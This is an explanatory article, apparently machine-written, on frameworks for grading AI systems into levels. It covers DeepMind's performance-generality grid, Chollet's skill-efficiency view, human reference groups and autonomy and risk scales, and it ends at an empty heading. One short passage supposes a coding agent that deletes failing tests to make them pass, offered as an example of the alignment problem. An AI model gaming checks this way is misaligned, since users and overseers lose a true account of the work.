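# Frameworks for grading artificial intelligence into levels

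## What it means to grade AI into levels

A level scheme is an ordered set of categories into which people sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or particular uses of them. Engineers drew up the first such schemes for automated machinery in the 1970s. Researchers, companies and governments now use them to compare AI systems, track progress, decide how much a machine may do alone and set which safety measures it needs. Most schemes have a few numbered or named levels, but they differ in what they measure.

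A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that reads a software project, edits its files, runs commands and checks the results. One example is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, which has been able to run on a model called Claude Fable 5.2 since November 2026. There are at least three ways to grade a coding agent.

One way to grade an AI system's programming ability is to compare its work with that of professional programmers. This usually takes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the person who maintains the project would accept them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on that test, against 32.4% for its predecessor. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which sets real freelance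 projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. To turn such scores into levels, somebody still has to choose the reference group (the people with whom the scheme compares the system) and decide what score each level requires.

Another way to grade an agent is by what it may do without approval. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code manual, describes several settings. In Manual mode the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. "Accept edits" mode lets it change files in its working folder freely, and plan mode limits it to research and proposals until the user approves the plan. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, and a bypass mode removes nearly all the checks. A user can switch modes during a session by pressing two keys. Switching changes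 the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person deciding or approving, but not the underlying model. It also changes oversight, meaning how people check what a system does and whether they can correct or stop it, since in auto mode the second model does much of the checking.

The remaining grade, for harm, comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1, an earlier model in the same family. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached a threshold called CB-1, at which a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The model fell short of CB-2, which would require it to substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

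A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. Fable 5.2 in Manual mode, for example, is a very able programmer with little autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the opposite case, an agent that has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but can do little because its only tool is a calculator. Potential harm does not closely track capability or autonomy. A model that knows weapons chemistry is dangerous even if it only answers questions, and a mediocre agent with every check switched off can wipe a company's database. Safeguards also change the harm grade. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is open to everybody, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations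 must apply for access to Mythos.

None of the three grades shows whether the agent does what its user means. Suppose a programmer tells it to make the failing tests pass, and it deletes the tests. It has followed the instruction as worded and stayed within its permissions, but the result is useless. Making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend is called the alignment problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a major safety problem with no current solution.

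### Narrow, general and superintelligent

The most familiar scheme has three levels. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small, defined set of tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which person and which tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers also disagree about whether ASI must outperform individuals or whole organisations.

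Nobody designed these levels as a set, and the idea for the top one came first. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later replaced Good's term with "superintelligence".

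The middle level, artificial general intelligence (AGI), revives the field's original aim. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a field called artificial intelligence in 1955, they meant machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. That proved hard, and the field turned to solving one type of problem at a time, as *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) recounts. By 2001 a few researchers wanted to return to the original aim and planned a book about it. In 2002 three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, settled on "artificial general intelligence" for the title. Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, but the book and a conference series running since 2006 spread it among researchers, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). The lowest level may have been the last to get its name. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025)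 credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil with introducing "narrow AI" in 2005, as a contrast to AGI.

This history helps to explain why the ladder's two steps measure different things. The step from narrow to general is an increase in generality, the range of tasks a system does at a given standard. The step from general to superintelligent is an increase in performance, how well it does them. As the science journalist Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Bostrom used the term "domain-specific" superintelligence for systems that are superhuman but narrow, and *AI as IA* (2025) gives the chess computer Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero as examples. A three-rung ladder has no good place for such systems, which is one reason Google DeepMind's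 researchers later put performance and generality on separate axes.

Today's language models are also hard to class as narrow or general. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) classes generative AI as narrow. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts do the same, listing ChatGPT beside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Yet they define a narrow system as one that performs "a single narrow function", which is an odd way to describe a program that drafts contracts and debugs code. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that such models already were AGI because they could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between narrow and general AI, so the two sides could agree on every test result and still classify ChatGPT differently.

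Some writers propose adding levels. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) puts "general-purpose AI" above narrow AI and then separates systems that compete with average people from those that compete with experts. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, complains that the field has almost no language for what lies between narrow and general AI, and proposes a stage for systems that need no hand-tuned settings. The first proposal divides the existing scale more finely, while Kriuk's changes what the scale measures, from the range of tasks a system can do to the number of settings an engineer must tune.

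### Searle's weak and strong AI

Many texts use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, including *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* and *Keep the Future Human*. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) calls the first of its three categories "narrow (or weak)". The term "weak AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it in 1980 with a different meaning.

Searle used "weak AI" for the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands. His best-known argument against strong AI describes a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows a rulebook so well that the written replies pass for a native speaker's. Searle assumed perfect performance and still denied that anything in the room understood Chinese.

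The two distinctions are independent. A machine that outperformed every human expert at every task without any understanding or consciousness would be a superintelligence, but it wouldn't support the claim of strong AI. A program with slight understanding and few skills, if such a thing could exist, would confirm strong AI and still be narrow. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves open whether such a system would have conscious experience. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets strong AI aside because scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious, and grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it.

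People who confuse "weak" AI with narrow AI will naturally confuse "strong" AI with general AI, and may then think that a company announcing AGI is announcing a conscious machine. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something like having a soul.

### What the order of the levels leaves out

Level schemes are ordinal scales, which rank categories without measuring the distance between them. A system at level 4 ranks above one at level 3 by an unknown amount, and the step from level 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

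The distances between the levels that Morris and colleagues defined depend on the unit of measurement. Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and level 5 means outperforming everyone. The steps shrink from 40 to 9 to 1 in percentile points, but they may not shrink that way in ability. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile lies about 1.28 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the middle, and the 99th lies about 1.04 further on, so those two steps are similar in size. Level 5 has no upper limit, so it includes both a program slightly better than the best human and one a thousand times better.

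Arithmetic on levels is unreliable because the numerals mark only ranks, not the distances between them. Suppose agent A earns levels 1 and 4 on two tasks, while agent B earns 3 and 3. B has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renaming level 4 "level 10" would preserve the ranking of the levels, but A would then average 5.5 and beat B, though neither agent has changed. Any scheme that grades a system on many tasks needs an aggregation rule, which combines the separate scores into one grade. Requiring a given level on most tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, avoids the assumption about spacing that averaging makes.

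The same problem affects forecasts. If a system moves from level 2 to level 3 in a year, that is not by itself a reason to expect it to reach level 4 a year later. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and that a system that learned how to acquire new skills might reach the next level much faster.

### Scales that describe and scales that decide

The performance levels of Morris and colleagues are meant to describe systems, so if someone puts a system at the wrong level, the label should be corrected. Other scales work as targets, and a company that adopts one also states the direction in which it intends to develop its technology. In July 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking its progress towards software that surpasses human abilities (Sina, *OpenAI推五级评估系统！评估AI能力达到什么水平*, 2026).

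Reaching a level on a scale can also trigger a rule. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic has since loosened the link between levels and required protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists capability thresholds and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each, "rather than AI Safety Levels". Feng and colleagues instead propose that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate in a given setting. The developer would need another certificate if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new setting.

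Errors matter more once a grade carries duties, because a dangerous system graded too low goes without protections and a harmless one graded too high is burdened unnecessarily. The developer often runs the tests and has a stake in the result. Vague terms such as "most tasks" and "skilled adults", which do little harm in a descriptive scheme, become grounds for dispute.

### The main schemes

The autonomy scales are the oldest. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back through SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation, to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels, which described the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table lists the autonomy scales alongside those for ability and danger.

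| Scheme | What it grades | Number of levels | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, general, superintelligent | Range of tasks and ability, on one line | 3 | Artificial superintelligence |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Whether person or computer decides and acts | 10 | Computer decides and acts, ignoring the person |
| SAE J3016 | How much of the driving the vehicle does | 6 (0 to 5) | Full driving automation |
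| Morris and colleagues, performance | Ability compared with people's, separately for narrow and general systems | 6 (0 to 5) | Superhuman |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The part AI plays in a person's task | 6 (0 to 5) | AI as an agent |
| OpenAI's 2024 scale | Progress towards surpassing people | 5 | AI that can do the work of an organisation |
| Feng and colleagues | The part left to the user | 5 (1 to 5) | User as an observer |
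| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | Dangerous abilities and the protections they call for | No fixed number | None set |

There are many more schemes, some for a single trade. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, has five levels for software development, AL0 to AL4. Level numbers, and sometimes words, mean different things in different schemes. In Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", a system that waits until a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, level 3 is "user as a consultant", where the agent leads the work and asks the person for advice. The top levels often describe systems that do not yet exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several autonomy scales, notes that they include fully autonomous agents although none is yet in operation.

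## Google DeepMind's levels of performance and generality

In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind posted a paper that proposed grading AI systems separately on performance and generality. The scheme therefore has a separate category for systems that are superhuman but narrow, such as chess programs. Meredith Ringel Morris was the lead author, and the co-authors included Shane Legg, who had helped choose the term AGI two decades earlier. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2024, and the researchers revised it in September 2025.

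The scheme is a grid with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The table gives the threshold for each row and the main examples that Morris and colleagues placed in each cell.

| Level of performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
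| 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, toxicity detectors; the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | No example |
| 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | No example |
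| 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | No example |
| 5, Superhuman: better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence; no example |

SHRDLU, in the table, is a program from about 1970 that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay, so it can handle almost any task, but the intelligence comes from people. The bottom right cell is the paper's definition of superintelligence, one of several in use.

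The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. For written English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in the language, a much larger group than professional writers. Level 1 (Emerging) uses unskilled people as the comparison, so reaching Competent means meeting a higher standard set by a different group. A program that translates Finnish far better than someone who knows no Finnish, but worse than the median translator, is still Emerging.

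The 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" without changing its threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had used the term "Exceptional AGI" that April to mark the limit of Google DeepMind's safety plan. The plan covers systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

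The performance axis has six steps, but the generality axis has only two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025, as *Defining AI Agents* recounts, and proposed five degrees of generality instead:

1. mastery of one task, such as a single game
2. mastery of a family of related tasks, such as board games
3. mastery of several unlike domains
4. mastery of most human cognitive domains
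5. mastery of all of them

Their complaint is fair. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, yet the grid classes both as "narrow". It also lists the language models of 2023 twice, as Competent Narrow AI for their best tasks and as Emerging AGI overall, because it has no column for a system that is good at a dozen tasks and poor at the rest.

*OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, keeps the two axes and divides generality into three scopes. But it measures performance by how far an agent can work without human help. This is closer to autonomy, which Morris and colleagues had put on a separate scale.

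### Six principles and the definitions they exclude

Morris and colleagues drew up the grid after examining nine existing definitions of AGI or similar concepts. From these they derived six principles that any definition should satisfy.

Morris and colleagues first argue that a definition of AGI should describe what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. This excludes Searle's strong AI, which requires a mind, and Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, under which AGI had to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Modern language models are capable even though they don't learn as people do, so a definition can't require likeness to a brain. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. Morris and colleagues share Turing's preference for asking what a machine can do over asking whether it thinks,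 but they reject the test because language models already pass some versions of it and it often shows only how easily a program can fool people.

A definition must also cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues accept that such breadth is necessary, but reply that a model which writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough at those tasks for them to count.

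The tasks should be cognitive and metacognitive, but need not be physical. Metacognitive abilities include learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for help. A system therefore does not have to pass the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also does not have to be a competent cook in any kitchen, one of five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system without one can still be AGI.

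Morris and colleagues require systems to be judged on potential, not deployment, in response to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They read this as implying that the system must be in use and earning money. If a country banned AI doctors, for example, a system able to practise medicine would replace no doctors there, but in their view its ability would be enough. The charter does not clearly require deployment, so the principle may exclude only one reading of it.

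Their next requirement is ecological validity, meaning that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even where other tasks would be easier to score automatically. This counts against OpenAI's focus on economic work, because people value more than money. It counts more heavily against the "Modern Turing Test" of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the long, realistic task but dislike the target, because a system that pursues only profit may do harm.

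Finally, a definition should describe several stages on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. Almost every competing definition fails this requirement, but most still correspond to a level in the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, corresponds to Competent AGI, as do Suleyman's and roboticist Murray Shanahan's. The paper places OpenAI's definition at Exceptional AGI but gives no reason, and a system that outperformed the median worker at most jobs might meet the wording of OpenAI's charter at level 2.

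This scheme settles part of the dispute over whether ChatGPT was AGI, since both sides can agree to call it "Emerging AGI". But its labels may also cause confusion. The label for every general system from level 1 upwards contains "AGI" or "superintelligence", although "Levels of AGI" says that level 2 best matches what most people had meant by AGI. A company could therefore use the scheme's own vocabulary to announce "AGI" when its system had only reached level 1.

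### Grading ChatGPT and AlphaFold

The paper's best-known grading puts the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1, Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals as general systems, then graded them task by task. They rated the models Competent at short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most tasks, so the models were graded level 1 overall.

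The last step is mechanical, but the earlier ones are estimates. The authors did not measure how ChatGPT's essays ranked against those of fluent adults, or count the tasks on which it reached each level. They write that they "posit" the grade and that the examples are approximate. Because ChatGPT's performance was so uneven, its overall grade depends heavily on the number of tasks at each level. They recommend that developers publish the full mix of levels alongside the overall grade.

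The 2025 revision doesn't assess the models of 2025 or 2026. It changed a label but kept the old examples. Its grading of chatbots is still dated September 2023, and the newest system in the grid is Gemini, which Google announced that December. The revision therefore doesn't support Todd's reading of it, in *Do we already have AGI?*, as meaning that AI has still reached only the Emerging level.

Morris and colleagues gave the top grade for narrow systems to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold counts as narrow because it does one job. The top grade requires a system to outperform everyone, and they judged that AlphaFold predicts structures better than the world's top scientists.

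Few would dispute that, but it is unclear which people the program is being compared with. Biologists normally determine a protein's shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, or with software, rather than working it out themselves from the sequence. If the comparison is with unaided people, a much weaker program would also have beaten them all. If scientists may use the best rival software, the result measures that software as much as the scientists. Morris and colleagues recognise the general difficulty and leave open whether people should have tools in such comparisons. For self-driving cars, they suggest that the useful comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids.

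Shah and colleagues describe AlphaFold as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. AlphaFold's grade of Superhuman Narrow AI does not depend on this claim about what happens inside the program.

The placement of DALL-E 2 is also rough. It is rated Expert, which should mean that it beats 90% of skilled adults. The authors justify the rating by saying that it makes better pictures than "most people are able to draw", but most people are not skilled at drawing, so the comparison is with the wrong group. They add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because ordinary users struggle to write prompts that bring out its best work.

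### No benchmark, task list or pass mark

The paper leaves its definition of a general system unfinished, with no benchmark or list of tasks, so better measurements alone would not make these grades exact. Morris and colleagues say that choosing the tasks is too complex for one group and should involve many institutions and disciplines. They say a good benchmark would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning new skills, and would include some open-ended tasks that people would have to judge. Google DeepMind took up the problem of measurement in a 2026 proposal.

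The paper also doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. It requires a given performance on "most" tasks in one place and on "the majority" of a future benchmark in another. Yet the authors expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and they decline to name a figure.

The choice of how many tasks a system must pass can move it by several levels. On an imaginary benchmark of 100 tasks, a system might beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 55, fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles on 25, and do better than an unskilled person but worse than the median skilled adult on the last 20. If a bare majority is enough, the system is Exceptional AGI. If it must pass three-quarters of the tasks, it is Competent, since it reaches at least that level on 80. If it must pass nine-tenths, it is Emerging. Nothing in the paper rules out any of these grades.

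Whoever writes the task list has similar power. A list that counts algebra, geometry and statistics as three tasks and all of conversation as one will favour a system that is good at mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this a central objection to definitions that rely on performance. It argues that a result is only as general as the tasks it covers, and that the party claiming AGI usually picks those tasks and can widen or narrow the list afterwards.

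As a partial answer, Morris and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, so that developers cannot prepare for a fixed list. They argue that the remaining failures would eventually be too odd to matter. However, grades would be less stable, because a system could lose a level without changing if testers found a new task that it does badly.

### Chollet's objection

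Judging only a system's capabilities ignores how it acquired them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had argued in 2019 that intelligence lies in how a system acquires skills. A developer can make a program good at chess by building in knowledge of the game or by having it play millions of practice games. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill. Skill gained this way is weak evidence of how the program would handle an unfamiliar game.

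Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Two of the terms in this definition need explaining. Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is what it then goes through while learning. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and levels of skill, the measure is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

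where generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already seen. If two programs reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, but one needed a thousand times the priors and experience, it scores a thousandth as much. On Morris and colleagues' grid the two would have the same grade. The full definition measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that would do the job. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so in practice researchers need a substitute.

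Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation, according to how unfamiliar a situation a system can handle:

- **None.** The system meets nothing new. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game is an example.
- **Local generalisation.** It handles new cases of a familiar task, as when an image classifier recognises a cat in a photograph it has never seen.
- **Broad generalisation.** It copes with a wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee. A car that could drive itself anywhere would need this, and so would a robot that passed the coffee test.
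- **Extreme generalisation.** It handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met before. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were living things, above all people.

These degrees differ from the grid's columns and from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five degrees, which count the tasks a system has mastered. A system trained separately on each of ten thousand tasks could master them all and still fail at a new one. It would be broad in the grid's sense but capable only of local generalisation.

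Morris and colleagues include learning new skills in their description of the general column. Citing Chollet, they call this ability essential to generality because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. A system with ten thousand fixed skills that could not learn another would therefore not fully meet this description.

How far this answers the objection depends on the pass mark, which the paper does not set. It also leaves open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. If they are not, a system could fail at learning and still pass most of the benchmark. Making learning compulsory would solve this problem, but the test would also need to limit practice, because a program that learns a card game in twenty hands and one that needs twenty million may end up equally good. If the task is to learn the game in twenty hands, only the first program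 passes, and testers can treat efficiency as a capability and compare it with people's.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, is close to this. It puts an AI agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends partly on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The trade magazine R&D World reports that, with this adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it generally plays within the human range of efficiency. Faisal's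 *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with an adapter.

These results weaken the claim, based on Chollet's argument, that current systems have skills but cannot efficiently learn new ones. They do not refute his definition of intelligence, because his formula divides by both an agent's earlier training and the actions it takes inside a game, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions. Systems can also differ in the other resources they use. On the earlier ARC puzzles, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

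The choice between the two views depends on what the grade is for. An employer deciding whether to use a system for bookkeeping needs to know how well it keeps books, and has little reason to care how much training that took. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises performance definitions, but says their strongest defence is that once a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, a further test of generality can look like metaphysics. Chollet's measure is more useful for judging how the same system will handle a job that does not exist yet, because past skill is a poor guide to that.

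An agent that learns quickly may not retain what it learns. *Continual-ARC* (2026) notes that the ARC tests measure learning only within a single episode. It proposes a long stream of puzzles to check whether an agent still has a skill when a similar puzzle returns, and whether the skill helps with related but new puzzles. An agent that forgot its new skills after each episode could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. It could also satisfy Morris and colleagues' requirement to learn new skills, unless the benchmark's designers made retention part of the task.

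## Which people and which abilities set the standard

Google DeepMind's grid grades a system by comparing it with "skilled adults" on "most" tasks. Both phrases are vague. The everyday claim that an AI system has reached "human level" also has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a reference group, a set of abilities to test and a rule for combining the results. Two later proposals, from 2025 and 2026, cover these choices in more detail than the grid does and use different standards from each other.

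### Three reference groups

Morris and colleagues choose their "skilled adults" separately for each task, so a system that did heart surgery would have to compete with heart surgeons. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who again include Morris and Shane Legg, use one reference group for every task. It is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They wanted to cover the full range of human ability, but set limits on age and education because they reasoned that many useful skills develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling.

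*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets its standard by a type of person rather than a sample of people. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The paper has more than 30 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a program's rank. A hypothetical program that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of contract law might be at the 5th percentile of skilled adults, because nearly all contract lawyers would do better. The same score might be at the 97th percentile of a representative sample of people, most of whom would be guessing. Whether a well-educated adult would score 60 depends on whether a good education includes contract law.

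The representative sample therefore sets a low bar for specialist knowledge, which Burnell and colleagues include in their list of abilities. It works better for attention or reasoning, which everybody uses. The top of the scale is also hard to measure, because only two people in a sample of 200 are in the top 1%. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, and that a result at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

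Hendrycks and colleagues may set a standard for AGI that is higher than any individual adult could meet, although they say they do not want "a superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people collectively know. A system needs full marks to count as AGI, and their sample questions on general knowledge cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many experts in one of these subjects would fail a question on another.

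*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* nevertheless rates this definition highly for stating its reference group precisely. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Both can be right, because a definition can name a group clearly even if nobody has yet tested enough of its members on the same tasks.

### People with better tools

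The result also depends on which tools people may use. A program might outperform an accountant who has only a pencil but lose to an equally good accountant with a spreadsheet. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to take each test under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

They also want to test the whole AI system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and customers never use the bare model. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

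A model's score can depend heavily on the software used to test it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's adapter. With ARC Prize's standard software it scored 62.7%, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The lower score is better for comparing developers on equal terms, while the higher one is closer to what a customer could get with the right software.

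Tools can also change which ability a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about the French Revolution no longer tests its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues try to test each underlying ability, so that solving a task another way does not mask a weakness. Burnell and colleagues grade what a system accomplishes, however it does so, though they say that testers must decide how to handle tools for each test. A coding agent that saves notes to a file and reads them the next morning might therefore earn credit for memory under Burnell and colleagues' approach but not under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

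The standard also rises as people's tools improve. If people in the reference group may use whatever is normal at work in 2026, many of them will use AI. A system would then have to outperform people assisted by a similar system, and it could lose its grade when they got a better assistant. Testers could keep the scale stable by limiting people to pen and paper, but the comparison would apply to fewer real workplaces each year. A fixed standard is more useful for tracking progress over decades, while one that changes with people's tools is more useful for deciding whether to give a system someone's job.

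### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and the last two in the table combine several others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
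| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
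| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably |

They chose these faculties because people need them, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any one to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This is still a hypothesis. They say researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to practical performance, and that AI systems will develop abilities that are not on the list. Some systems can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light and has no human equivalent.

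Testing then has three stages:

1. **Assess the system.** Testers set it many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and in how hard people find them. The tasks should be private, so that the system has not met the answers in training, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. **Collect human baselines.** A large sample from the reference group does the same tasks under the same conditions.
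3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

A system gets ten percentiles, one for each faculty, and no overall grade. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses", one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They leave open how to combine scores from the tasks within a faculty. Testers could pool the scores or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions somebody gets right and how hard they are. Each percentile should come with a margin of uncertainty, partly because an AI system can give very different answers to the same question on different tries.

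All the profiles in the paper are hypothetical, because good tests do not yet exist for every faculty. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also note that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the answers. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* added executive functions to the list of gaps and announced a contest to design tests for all five. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the executive functions track. A new test can't supply a percentile until a sample of people has taken it. ARC Prize has a human baseline for each level of ARC-AGI-3, but those games cover only part of the list of faculties, mainly learning, planning and problem solving.

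Even a complete profile would leave out things that matter to a user. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed because it depends partly on hardware, though they want testers to measure it separately. They also exclude a system's propensities, such as how readily it takes risks and how well its values match people's. They say a profile cannot replace testing a system on the actual work before using it.

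### The Hendrycks score

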